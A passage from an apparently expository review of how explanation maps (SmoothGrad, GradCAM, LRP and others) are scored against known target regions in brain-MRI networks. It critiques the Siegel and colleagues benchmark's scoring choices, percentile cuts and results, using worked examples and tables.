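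For several targets, the network may not need the rest of the brain to account for global variation. Registration removes much of the variation in overall size before the scan reaches the network, so the volume of the hippocampus in a registered scan is already a relative volume, closer to the corrected target than to the raw one. The region's own appearance could also give clues to global variation, since its brightness could reflect the scanner settings and the width of the fluid spaces at its border could reflect general shrinkage.

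The other explanation is that the networks did use context but the maps did not show it. Global variation affects the whole brain, so a network could estimate it from very many voxels, each with a tiny weight. Before scoring a map, the researchers discarded everything below its 99th percentile, which would remove most of these voxels.

Suppose the target region has 4,000 voxels and the rest of the brain 1.5 million, and that each contains half of the map's total, spread evenly. A voxel in the region then scores 375 times as high as one outside. A cutoff that keeps the top 1%, or about 15,000 voxels, keeps the whole region and 11,000 of the voxels outside, which hold only 0.7% of the outside total. The share inside the region rises from 50% to 99%, so the map would look almost perfect even though the network relies on context from the rest of the brain for half its calculation. If the percentile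 also counts the empty space around the head, the cutoff keeps more voxels, but the share inside is still about 96%.

Siegel and colleagues tried five cutoffs, including none, and chose the 99th percentile because it gave the highest scores in nearly all cases. So the maps generally looked less accurate when more of them was kept. What the cutoff removed may have been noise, as the researchers assume, but it may also have included the context. However, if a network had estimated the global variation from one conspicuous place, such as the ventricles, its map should still have had a hotspot there after the cutoff.

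A hotspot would not prove that the network uses that region as context either. In the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, suppression should have made the watermark score higher for networks trained with uninformative watermarks than for networks that had never seen one. But a visible watermark scored highly for every group of networks, and its role in training made little difference. So when LRP highlights the ventricles in a test whose target is far from them, the cause may be their sharp edges, even if the network does need some context.

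### Training a network on the region alone

Comparing the R² of a model trained only on the region with that of a network trained on whole scans could separate these explanations. The region-only model is one of the controls missing from the masking test.

For the corrected hippocampus, the whole-scan network reached 0.72. If a region-only model reached 0.70, the rest of the brain would add almost nothing, and a map confined to the region would be right by both standards unless the whole-scan network used context it didn't need. If the region-only model reached only 0.30, the whole-scan network would have to get much of its accuracy from combining the region with the rest of the brain. SmoothGrad's map would then be missing an important part of the calculation, and some of the colour that other methods put outside the region could be correct.

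The large gap would be more conclusive, provided the region-only training had worked properly. Similar scores would show that a network does not need context, but a particular network might still use it. The tester could check by altering only the rest of the scan and measuring how much that network's predictions change.

As in the masking test, the tester has to train a new network. If the tester instead set the rest of the brain to zero for the existing network in the worked example, the network would predict s + g. Its mean squared error would be 3, and its R² would fall to 1 − 3/1 = −2, whereas a network trained on the region alone would reach 0.25.

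The width of the border matters as much here as in the masking test. With a 20 mm border, a region-only model for the hippocampus would have a good deal of the surrounding brain in its input, and that tissue could provide the context it needs. Training one model with a 2 mm border and another with a 20 mm border would show whether nearby tissue provides that context.

The two intensity targets would be a good place to start. The researchers rescaled the brightness of every scan with the same two constants, so scans probably still differed in overall brightness. A pallidum may therefore look bright only because the whole scan is bright, and the obvious way to check is to compare it with other tissue. Training one region-only model for each of the ten targets would take about as much computation as the masking test did.

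## Scoring a map against the target region

A researcher who accepts the target region as the correct answer still has to decide how to compare a map with it. A map assigns a number to each of about seven million voxels and will never match the outline of a hippocampus exactly. Siegel and colleagues measure how much of the map's total value lies inside the region, whether the region stands out from other regions, and whether anything far away stands out more.

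### Relevance mass accuracy

Their main score comes from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020), which uses computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects. A network answers a question about a scene, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, and the map should highlight the object in question. For the same scene, the correct map changes with the question, much as it changes with the corrected target for the same brain scan.

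Older tests often measured how closely a map's highlighted area matched an object's outline. Arras and colleagues object that a network may need only part of an object, so a correct map need not fill the outline. Their relevance mass accuracy (RMA) only requires that most of the map's total falls inside:

RMA = Σ m(v) over voxels in T / Σ m(v) over all voxels

Here m(v) is the map's score at voxel v, which must not be negative, and T is the target region. An RMA of 0.8 means that 80% of the map's total score lies inside the region. The same paper defines relevance rank accuracy, which is based on the top-ranked pixels. Oliveira and colleagues used this score for their lesion maps.

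### True and false positive rates

For the true positive rate (TPR), Siegel and colleagues rank the regions of the brain by the 99th percentile of the map's scores in each. They count a hit if the target region is among the top three:

TPR = number of people with a hit / number of people

The scoring did not require the target ridge to rank first, because an adjacent groove sometimes ranked very high and can contain real information about the ridge's border.

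The ranking follows a procedure from their brain-age analysis, which starts with 191 regions and keeps only the higher-scoring side of each left–right pair, leaving 101. With 101 regions, a random ranking would produce a hit 3% of the time. It is unclear from their description whether they also kept only the higher-scoring side here. If they did, a map that highlights the right hippocampus instead of the left would count as a hit.

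For the false positive rate (FPR), they grow the target region by 2 cm to get a larger zone D. A person's map counts as a false positive if any score outside D exceeds the 99th percentile of the scores inside D:

FPR = number of people with max(m outside D) > P₉₉(m inside D) / number of people

This differs from the false positive attribution rate in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which is the share of a map's total outside the correct region, or 1 − RMA.

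### Three maps, three verdicts

Suppose that a tiny brain has 1,000 voxels in ten regions of 100 voxels each. One region is the target, three are neighbours within 2 cm, and six are farther away. Consider three maps:

- The faint map gives every voxel in the target a 2 and every other voxel a 1.
- The hotspot map gives every voxel in the target a 10 and five voxels in one distant region a 20. Everything else gets 0.
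- The near miss gives every voxel in the target a 5, and the voxels in the three neighbours 10, 9 and 8. Everything else gets 0.

| Map | RMA | Rank of the target | False positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint | 200 / 1,100 = 0.18 | 1st (hit) | No (1 is below 2) |
| Hotspot | 1,000 / 1,100 = 0.91 | 2nd (hit) | Yes (20 is above 10) |
| Near miss | 500 / 3,200 = 0.16 | 4th (miss) | No (0 is below 10) |

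The hotspot map has by far the best RMA but is the only false positive. The faint map has more than four fifths of its total outside the target, yet it scores perfectly on the other two measures. The near-miss map has almost the same RMA as the faint map but misses the target.

The FPR's threshold also depends on how concentrated the map is. For a spherical region of 4 cubic centimetres, the zone D covers about 111 cubic centimetres, so about 1,100 voxels lie above its 99th percentile. If a map brightly highlights only 500 voxels, all in the target, the threshold falls among the faint values in the rest of the zone. A faint speck in a distant region could then make an almost perfect map count as a false positive. A completely flat map, however, can never count as a false positive. The FPR is therefore informative only alongside a score that depends on the map highlighting the target.

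### What happens to a map before scoring

Before scoring each map, Siegel and colleagues take its absolute values, smooth it, divide it by its 99th percentile and discard everything below that percentile. They also adjust the mask of the target region to each person's anatomy and add a 2 mm border.

Taking absolute values makes a voxel count equally whether it raises or lowers the prediction. This is sensible for a target like volume, where the mask shows where the information is but not its direction. However, the researchers take absolute values before smoothing, and this order matters. Random noise in a gradient is positive in some voxels and negative in others, so smoothing first would largely cancel it. If the noise is independent from voxel to voxel, a filter with a width of 4 mm reduces it to about a fifteenth. After absolute values are taken, the noise can't cancel, and smoothing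 turns it into an even background at about 80% of the noise's original standard deviation. This puts noisy gradient maps at a disadvantage until the cut removes most of the background. But smoothing first could also cancel real positive and negative scores on either side of a region's border.

The smoothing also moves some of the score across the region's edge. Where the edge is flat, a voxel on it loses half its score to the outside. Adding a 2 mm border to the mask reduces this loss to about 12%. Siegel and colleagues add the border because the edge of a structure contains information about its volume, but the border also helps methods that mainly trace edges. They add no border to the masks for white-matter lesions, which differ from their surroundings in brightness and have less definite outlines.

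They fit the mask to each person using deformation fields from UK Biobank, which describe how that person's anatomy differs from the template. Without this step, a map that traced someone's caudate perfectly would be penalized wherever that caudate differed from the atlas. Dividing the map by its 99th percentile affects pictures and averages across people, but none of the three scores, since each compares parts of the same map.

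### What the cut leaves

The cut has the largest effect. In the tiny brain, keeping only the highest-scoring tenth of each map, plus ties, raises the faint map's RMA from 0.18 to 1.00. This puts it above the hotspot map, which stays at 0.91. The near miss drops to 0. Cutting helps any map whose highest scores lie in the target, even if they are only slightly higher than the rest.

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues measured this effect on real maps in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026). They made explanation maps for a network that detects AI-generated photographs, and checked whether the maps marked the part of a photograph that an AI tool had edited. Removing the lower 80% of values from their chosen map made it look tidier and raised its RMA from 0.28 to 0.48. But the map became slightly less informative, as its score for ranking edited pixels above unedited ones fell from 0.49 to 0.43.

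Siegel and colleagues do not say which voxels they used to calculate the 99th percentile, and the volume left after the cut depends on that choice. A full scan has 182 × 218 × 182 voxels, or about 7.2 million, so 1% is 72 cubic centimetres. That is more than all of the subcortical grey matter, which averages 54 cubic centimetres in UK Biobank, and many times the size of a caudate. If the percentile covers only the brain's roughly 1.5 million voxels, the cut leaves 15 cubic centimetres.

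Two remarks in their supplement suggest that they used the whole volume. They chose a lower cut for photographs because photographs contain less background than brain scans, a difference that wouldn't matter if they had excluded the background. They also call a cut at the 80th percentile minimally visible. The brain fills about a fifth of the volume, so this cut would remove little except background if the background scores lowest. If they had applied it to the brain alone, it would have removed four fifths of the map.

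The difference strongly affects RMA. Suppose the target's mask covers 7 cubic centimetres, roughly the size of a compact 4-cubic-centimetre region with a 2 mm border, and the cut keeps all of it. The table compares an evenly spread map with one that scores ten times as high in the target as elsewhere in the brain.

| What remains of the map | RMA, evenly spread | RMA, ten times as high in the target |
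|---|---|---|
| Whole brain (1,500 cm³) | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| 1% of the full volume (72 cm³) | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 1% of the brain (15 cm³) | 0.47 | 0.90 |

The same map can score 0.04, 0.52 or 0.90. The size of the target region matters too. If a map is spread evenly over 72 cubic centimetres and the target mask covers only 7, its RMA cannot exceed 0.10, even if the map includes the whole target. To reach 0.90 with the same volumes, the average voxel in the mask would have to score about 84 times as high as the average voxel in the map's other 65 cubic centimetres. A large structure such as the ventricle needs much less contrast to reach the same RMA.

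Siegel and colleagues preferred the cut with the highest scores. Choosing the best cut separately for each method and task changed the scores very little and kept the order of the methods, so this preference probably did not favour one method, which would have been a serious concern. Arras and colleagues are even more generous to the methods, trying ten ways of combining a pixel's colour channels and reporting the best for each method. Such choices matter less for comparing methods than for interpreting a single RMA, which is hard to do without knowing the cut.

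### What a map scores by chance

The simplest chance level for RMA is the region's share of the image. If a mask takes up 0.5% of the brain, a map with no relation to the target should have about 0.5% of its total there. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI*, tumours filled 1.6% of the image on average, so the best map from the GradCAM family scored 6.2 times chance even though about 90% of its total was outside the tumours.

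Real maps, however, are not evenly spread. They follow anatomical edges, avoid the background or consist of large blobs, regardless of what the network has learned. Han and Kim therefore measure chance by scoring random maps with the same procedure as real ones. A stricter comparison uses maps that have realistic structure but do not depend on the network. Kuturin and colleagues made this comparison on 200 edited photographs, using a pointing game that tests whether the highest point of a map lies in the edited area.

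| Map | RMA | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.17 | 8% |
| Blob in the centre | 0.22 | 56% |
| Edge filter | 0.25 | 65% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.16 | 21% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 30% |
| Occlusion (blurs one patch at a time) | 0.29 | 61% |

SmoothGrad has a higher RMA than random noise but a lower one than an edge filter that doesn't use the network at all. Kuturin and colleagues also blurred the areas that each map highlighted and measured how far the network's output fell. On this test, SmoothGrad clearly beat random noise, while the edge filter and the central blob did not. The edge filter had found the edited objects without identifying what influenced the network. The masks were also imperfect because the editing tools had changed pixels outside the intended areas.

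Siegel and colleagues compare explanation methods with each other but describe no such null maps. Their use of ten targets partly makes up for this. A map that doesn't depend on the network can have an average RMA of at most about 10% across the targets, or slightly more where the enlarged masks of neighbouring structures overlap. Only three of the ten targets can be in its top three, so its average TPR cannot exceed 30%. The FPR has no comparable limit, since a flat map gets a perfect score of zero for every target.

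*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating an explanation as a statistical hypothesis. Researchers compute the same score for networks with random weights, or for networks trained on shuffled labels, and check how often these do as well as the real one. With B such networks,

p = (1 + number scoring at least as high) / (B + 1)

The lowest possible p-value is 0.048 with twenty networks and 0.0099 with a hundred. Generating random weights takes almost no processor time, but training twenty brain networks on shuffled targets would take about 40 days of it for each real target. How much of a network the researchers randomise also matters. In the tumour study, replacing only the final layer left maps from two networks fairly similar to the originals, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.43.

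Siegel and colleagues could also run a control without training any new networks. They could score the maps from each of their ten existing networks against all ten masks, for example the putamen network's maps against the caudate's mask, giving 100 combinations. Each network's maps should score highest on that network's own target. If every network's maps scored well in the ventricle, the method would be marking the ventricle regardless of the task. This comparison keeps the scans, the network design and the processing the same.

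### Testing the scores themselves

A score can be misleading even with a good null comparison. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) tested popular scores that don't require a known answer. One, Average Drop, multiplies the image by the map and measures how much confidence the network loses. A map with a value of 0.5 almost everywhere only dims the image, so the network loses little confidence. This useless map scored about as well as real ones.

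They then placed coloured shapes on busy backgrounds, using the same backgrounds for every class so that only the shape could reveal the class. Networks classified about 99% of the images correctly. Of the scores they compared, Average Drop agreed least with how closely the maps matched the shapes. ROAD, which removes pixels in order of importance using Rong and colleagues' filling method, did better, but it depends only on that order. When they raised every value in a map to the power of one eighth, which makes the map look much more diffuse, its ROAD score stayed at 0.71, while their own composite score fell from 0.83 to 0.63. The composite score agreed best with the known answers on their images, but on a second dataset it did about as well as ROAD.

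RMA has the opposite weakness, since it depends on the size of the values as well as their order. Squaring every value in the faint map leaves the order of the voxels unchanged but raises its RMA from 0.18 to 400 / 1,300 = 0.31. This could happen in practice, as Arras and colleagues include squared gradients among the variants they test. Squaring would not change the TPR or the FPR, which is a good reason to report them alongside RMA.

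Other scores would avoid some of these problems. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software for testing explanations of time series, and can adjust its ranking scores for how much of the input the correct region covers. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) compares the whole distribution of importance with a known one. This comparison would be stricter than RMA, but it needs a correct value for every voxel, and a corrected target specifies only a region.

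Using more scores will not necessarily produce agreement about which method is best. The review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites evidence that a method that ranks highest on one popular score often ranks lowest on another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces such reversals to different definitions of what it means to reflect a model's behaviour. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) separates scores based on location from scores based on altering the image, because a faithful map of a network that uses context will score badly on location.

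### Figures that show only the order

Siegel and colleagues present their main RMA results as a coloured grid, with a row for each task and a column for each explanation method. They rescale every row:

rescaled score = (RMA − lowest in the row) / (highest in the row − lowest in the row)

The best method in each row always gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If three methods have RMAs of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 on one task, and 0.20, 0.35 and 0.80 on another, both rows become 0, 0.25 and 1. The rows have identical colours, even though all three methods fail on the first task and one does well on the second.

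The researchers chose this rescaling because it makes it easy to see which method scores best across tasks of very different difficulty. But a map with a dark cell can still be poor, and adding one very bad method to the comparison would make most of the others look better. The raw RMAs are in separate tables. The supplement lists true and false positive rates for several methods without rescaling, which can be read directly as shares of people.

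## Which explanation methods find the right region

Siegel and colleagues used these scores to compare the most common explanation methods in brain imaging. SmoothGrad highlighted the right region for almost everyone. GradCAM missed it for most people on four of eight targets, and LRP often gave its highest values to places more than 2 cm away. The researchers attribute these failures to a mismatch between brain scans and the photographs these methods were designed for. Another possible cause, judging from the methods' formulas, is that these networks predict a number instead of a class.

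### How each method computes a map

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the scan:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∂S(x + εₖ)/∂x

Here S is the network's output for scan x, and each εₖ is a new sample of random noise. Siegel and colleagues kept the software's defaults of 20 copies and a noise level of 0.1, so the noise had a standard deviation of a tenth of the scan's brightness range. A single gradient can change erratically between nearly identical scans, and averaging reduces this variation. The averaged map shows how sensitive the prediction is to each voxel, which differs from how much the voxel contributed to one person's prediction. For a linear network, SmoothGrad would produce the same map for everyone.

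Input × Gradient multiplies each voxel's value by its gradient:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

A voxel with a value of zero gets no score, so zero is the reference. DeepLift lets the user choose the reference. In a linear step, input i contributes wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ), where wᵢ is its weight and x̄ is the reference scan. In a non-linear step, DeepLift replaces the gradient with the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input. The contributions add up to S(x) − S(x̄). The reference for the brain scans was the average of 10,000 T1 scans.

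LRP passes shares of the prediction, called relevance, back from layer to layer. Let aᵢ be the value of unit i and wᵢⱼ its weight in unit j of the next layer, so that its contribution is zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ. The basic rule, LRP-0, divides each unit's relevance R in proportion to these contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₘ zₘⱼ) Rⱼ

In these networks, most units output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For an active unit, the sum in the denominator is therefore the unit's own value aⱼ, if the sum includes any constant the unit adds. Suppose that Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂S/∂aⱼ in one layer. The rule then gives, for the layer below,

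Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / aⱼ) · aⱼ · ∂S/∂aⱼ = aᵢ · ∂S/∂aᵢ

The same relation holds in every layer down to the voxels, where it is the formula for Input × Gradient.

In practice, most people use composite LRP, which applies different rules in different layers:

- LRP-ε adds a small number to the denominator, so that scores do not explode when it is close to zero.
- LRP-z⁺ ignores negative contributions and divides the relevance among the positive ones.
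- LRP-α2β1 treats the two kinds separately. The positive contributions share twice the unit's relevance, and the negative ones share the same amount as the unit's relevance with the sign reversed.
- The flat rule ignores values and weights, and divides relevance evenly among the voxels that a filter covers.

Siegel and colleagues tested four combinations of LRP rules. All four used LRP-ε in the last layer and either LRP-z⁺ or LRP-α2β1 in the middle layers. The first layer used either the same rule as the middle layers or the flat rule.

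GradCAM works with the output of one chosen layer, normally the last convolutional one. Let Aₖ(v) be the output of filter k at position v, and N the number of positions:

αₖ = (1/N) Σᵥ ∂S/∂Aₖ(v)

map(v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(v))

A standard ResNet-50 halves the resolution five times before this layer. For a scan of 182 × 218 × 182 voxels, that leaves a grid of about 6 × 7 × 6 positions, each roughly 32 mm wide.

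### Same predictions, different maps

A small example shows an important difference between these methods. Suppose a scan consists of two values, 3 for the target region and 2 for the rest of the brain. Two networks both predict the region minus the rest, but they calculate it differently:

Network A: u = max(0, region − rest), prediction = u

Network B: u = max(0, 5 + rest − region), prediction = 5 − u

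The hidden unit u is 1 in network A and 4 in network B, and both networks predict 1. They make the same prediction for every scan in which the region exceeds the rest by 0 to 5. For DeepLift, the reference scan has values of 2.5 and 2. The composite rules here assign no relevance to the constant 5.

| Method | A: region | A: rest | B: region | B: rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (with little noise) | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
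| Input × Gradient, LRP-0 | +3 | −2 | +3 | −2 |
| DeepLift | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| LRP-z⁺ | +1 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| LRP-α2β1 | +2 | −1 | +4 | −8 |

The first three rows are the same for both networks. But LRP-z⁺ assigns all relevance to the region in network A and to the rest of the brain in network B. LRP-α2β1 puts two thirds of the total absolute relevance in the region for A but only one third for B. Maps from these two methods depend on both what a network computes and how it arranges the arithmetic.

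GradCAM has a similar weakness. After its last convolutional layer, a ResNet averages each filter's output over all positions and predicts a weighted sum of the averages. GradCAM's sum Σₖ αₖAₖ(v) is therefore proportional to what position v adds to the prediction, which makes it a sound basis for a map. But GradCAM replaces negative values with zero. If a position u in the last layer adds 1 to the prediction in network A and subtracts 4 in network B, GradCAM highlights u in A but leaves the map blank in B, even though B's prediction depends entirely on u.

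### The results for eight targets

The benchmark used T1 scans from 45,760 people and a ResNet-50 for each target. The first table gives true positive rates, the share of people for whom the target region ranked among the top three. The GradCAM columns correspond to the network's four groups of layers, from first to last.

| Target | GradCAM, group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (standard) | SmoothGrad |
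|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum intensity | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Putamen intensity | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Caudate volume | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Hippocampus volume | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Short insular gyrus thickness | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Postcentral gyrus thickness | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Orbital gyrus area | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
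| Gyrus rectus area | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.99 |

SmoothGrad found the right region even for the short insular gyrus, where the network explained only 27% of the target's variance. A network that predicts poorly can still base its predictions on the right region, so low accuracy alone is no reason to expect the map to highlight the wrong one.

The second table gives false positive rates, the share of people whose map had a conspicuously high score more than 2 cm from the target.

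| Target | LRP-α2β1 | LRP-α2β1, flat first layer | LRP-z⁺ | LRP-z⁺, flat first layer | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum intensity | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Putamen intensity | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Caudate volume | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Hippocampus volume | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Short insular gyrus thickness | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
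| Postcentral gyrus thickness | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Orbital gyrus area | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Gyrus rectus area | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

LRP did worst on the two thickness targets, and SmoothGrad had a high false positive rate only for one of them. Apart from the brain stem, these targets also have the largest number of significantly correlated voxels outside the mask, so some of the distant scores could reflect context that the networks used. But such context cannot explain most of LRP's errors, because for the short insular gyrus, SmoothGrad had a false positive rate of 0.04 on the same network for which LRP had rates of 0.86 to 0.99. LRP's distant highlights also tended to appear on both sides of the brain when the target was on one side.

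A map can highlight both the right region and a wrong one, so a false positive does not mean that LRP missed the target. But a neurologist who didn't already know the target's location couldn't tell which highlighted region was correct.

SmoothGrad also had higher relevance mass accuracy than every version of LRP and GradCAM, with p-values below 0.00001. The p-values account for variation between people but not for variation from retraining, because all the people in a test shared one trained network per target. The second experiment is better evidence on retraining, because Siegel and colleagues trained new networks and the methods showed the same pattern. These networks used DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the output of all earlier layers in its block. DenseNet-121 is still a convolutional network, and the researchers did not test transformers.

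### Why GradCAM missed some targets completely

Siegel and colleagues suggest two reasons for GradCAM's failures. First, its coarse grid blurs small structures. A cell 32 mm wide has a volume of about 33 cubic centimetres, while the mask for a compact structure of 4 cubic centimetres, including a 2 mm border, has a volume of about 7. Even a map that highlighted only the correct cell would therefore place only about a fifth of its total inside the mask. Second, GradCAM relies on late layers combining simple features into whole objects. Predicting a brain measurement may not require this. A lesion, for example, can be just a patch of unusually bright voxels.

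GradCAM's coarse resolution probably lowers its relevance mass accuracy, but it doesn't explain the true positive rates well. The caudate and putamen are close together and similar in size, yet standard GradCAM found the caudate in 84% of people and the putamen in none. Earlier layers have finer grids but did worse overall. In the first group, where the cells are only about 4 mm wide, the rates were close to the 3% expected from a random ranking.

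GradCAM's removal of negative values could explain the pattern better. Training standardises each target to a mean of zero, and a network can reach the right answer by starting from a low constant and adding to it, as in network A, or starting from a high constant and subtracting, as in network B. GradCAM can find the target region if its contribution is positive in nearly everyone, but deletes it if the contribution is negative in nearly everyone. This would produce mostly high or very low rates, and the standard version's rates do fall into two ranges, 0.61 to 0.84 and 0.00 to 0.14. The sign could also differ between layers, which would explain why the rate for the hippocampus fell from 0.65 in the third layer group to 0.06 in the fourth, while the rate for the caudate rose from 0.08 to 0.84.

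This is only a hypothesis, but it would be easy to test. The researchers could take absolute values instead of replacing negative values with zero, then score the maps from their existing networks again. If the putamen's rate rose sharply, much of GradCAM's failure would come from a setting unsuited to predicting numbers.

### Photographs reverse the ranking

Siegel and colleagues tested their idea of a domain mismatch by running the same methods on ImageNet photographs with a two-dimensional ResNet-50. The correct area was the outline of the labeled object. They dropped outlines that covered more than half the image, which left 7,769 of 12,419. LRP and GradCAM now had high relevance mass accuracy, and SmoothGrad did comparatively poorly.

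The reversal fits their explanation, but the two tests differ in more than the type of image:

| | Brain scans | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Network's output | Mostly a single number | A score for each class |
| Scores kept | Absolute values | Positive values only |
| Smoothing | 4 mm | None described |
| Cut | 99th percentile | 95th percentile |
| Correct area | A region, checked by masking for the corrected targets | The object's outline, not checked by masking |

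Several of these differences could affect the ranking. GradCAM's grid has 7 × 7 cells on a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, so an object that fills a fifth of the picture covers about ten cells, while a caudate in a brain image covers less than one. GradCAM could therefore do better on photographs just because the objects are larger.

The change from predicting classes to predicting numbers also matters. On the photographs, the methods explained the score for the correct class, which a network can raise by adding up evidence for that class. Such a network resembles network A, and ignoring negative contributions does little harm. The artificial diseases provide a partial check, because there the network classifies brain scans. LRP and GradCAM scored poorly there too, so the change of output is unlikely to explain everything. But about three quarters of those people were controls, whose correct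 output is negative, so scoring the patients separately would be fairer.

Keeping only positive values may also put SmoothGrad at a disadvantage. A negative LRP score marks evidence against the class, but a negative gradient means only that the class score would rise if the pixel were darker, which could easily be true of a black cat's fur. Discarding negative gradients can therefore remove pixels that support the correct class. Siegel and colleagues also say that SmoothGrad's noisy maps need smoothing, but they describe no smoothing for the photographs.

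Finally, an object's outline is a weak standard for judging an explanation map. A network may recognise a boat partly from the water around it, and a map that highlights the water would then be faithful but score badly. Objects in photographs also tend to stand out, so a method that just follows conspicuous features, as several did in the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, can score well without reflecting what the network learned. LRP's high scores on ImageNet are therefore not strong evidence that it explains photographs correctly.

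The comparison shows that a good result on outlined photographs is no reason to trust a method on brain scans. To show that the type of image causes the difference in results, the researchers would have to keep the rest of the test the same. For instance, they could construct a numerical target that depends on one part of a photograph, check that dependence by masking, and process the maps exactly as they did for the brain.

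### The case for LRP

Siegel and colleagues suspect that LRP's composite rules are at fault. LRP's developers refined these rules largely because the resulting maps looked clearer and outlined objects in photographs better. The basic idea of passing relevance back through the network seems sound, because Input × Gradient, which is equivalent to the basic LRP rule, did well in the benchmark. Siegel and colleagues used software by researchers close to the original LRP group and thank two of LRP's developers for discussing the implementation, so a simple mistake in applying LRP seems unlikely. But they kept the default settings and tested only four rule sets.

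They suggest three possible causes: the composite rules may shift relevance towards sharp boundaries between fluid and tissue, they may mishandle negative contributions when a network predicts a number, and unusually bright or dark voxels may inflate the scores.

In their own results, Input × Gradient did well even though it also multiplies by the voxels' values, so extreme brightness alone is an unlikely cause. Switching the first layer to the flat rule, which ignores brightness, lowered the false positive rate in all 16 comparisons. Averaged over the eight targets, the rate fell from 0.54 to 0.36 with LRP-α2β1 and from 0.56 to 0.42 with LRP-z⁺. Some of this drop may come from blurring, because the flat rule spreads out sharp peaks and the false positive rate depends on peaks. Most of the errors remained, so the most likely cause is the rules in the middle layers, where the composite versions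 treat positive and negative contributions differently from LRP-0.

The next step would be to change one layer's rule at a time and score each version on the same networks. According to a note in the supplement, the researchers moved a sensitivity analysis of LRP to a separate manuscript. They call LRP with its standard rules provisional in brain imaging. LRP could still be used with the basic rule, but it would then produce the same map as the much simpler Input × Gradient.

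Siegel and colleagues recommend SmoothGrad over Input × Gradient and DeepLift because of the references those two methods need, not because of its scores. They object that Input × Gradient uses zero as its reference, which in a brain scan means empty space or a scanning fault. This objection is questionable for their own networks, because they rescaled the scans so that zero stood for average brightness. If they computed the maps from the rescaled scans, the reference was a uniform grey block, which is still arbitrary but not empty space. For DeepLift, they consider an average brain an ad hoc reference, and a large set of reference scans would take too much computation. SmoothGrad needs no reference, but its user must choose how much noise to add.

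### LRP in a study of brain age

The dispute affects existing research because LRP is the second most common method in the surveys of brain imaging that Siegel and colleagues consulted. In *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*, published six months before the benchmark, Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025) used LRP to find which brain features their networks relied on to estimate age. They used ten networks for T1 scans and ten for FLAIR scans, and their main analysis covered 1,855 people aged 18 to 82. For each region, they correlated the summed LRP scores with the region's volume or thickness.

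The scores correlated most strongly with the volume of the right lateral ventricle (r = 0.69). Higher scores went with larger fluid spaces and, in most tissue regions, with smaller volumes. The networks' final constant was the average age in the sample, so a positive score meant evidence that a person was older than average. This fixes the starting point of the prediction, which was arbitrary in the two-network example, but the hidden layers can still arrange the calculation in different ways.

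These correlations are what one would expect if the networks measured the ventricles, but they are weak evidence that LRP puts its scores in the right place. LRP preserves the total, so the scores in a map add up to the difference between predicted and average age. Suppose that LRP always gave region r the same positive share pᵣ of that difference, whatever the network used:

region's score = pᵣ × (predicted age − average age)

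The region's score would then have the same correlation with its volume as predicted age does. Ventricles grow and tissue shrinks with age, so even this uninformative method would produce a strong positive correlation for the ventricles and negative ones for the tissue. Comparing people with the same predicted age would avoid the problem.

Another of their tests avoids this weakness by comparing places within the same brain. Perivascular spaces, the small fluid-filled channels around blood vessels, become more common with age. In the T1 maps, these spaces did not score higher than the rest of the brain, even when the researchers included the surrounding voxels. LRP therefore does not highlight every fluid-filled structure that changes with age, though channels this small may be a poor test of how it responds to large, sharp boundaries.

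Hofmann and colleagues warn that strong contrasts can produce spurious highlights, and they rely on group statistics to average out noise. This works for random errors but not for errors that recur in everyone's maps. In the benchmark, LRP's false highlights were still visible in maps averaged over many people.

### Two other comparisons on brain scans

Guo, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *Anatomic Interpretability in Neuroimage Deep Learning*, compared seven methods on networks that estimate age in healthy people and in patients with mild traumatic brain injury. To test the methods against a known answer, they edited the scans of 3,027 healthy people, giving white matter next to the lateral ventricles the brightness of fluid. The older the person, the more white matter they changed. A good explanation map should highlight this artificial enlargement of the ventricles.

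Integrated Gradients did best. It follows a straight path from a reference scan x̄ to the actual scan, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the difference between the two:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + t(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dt

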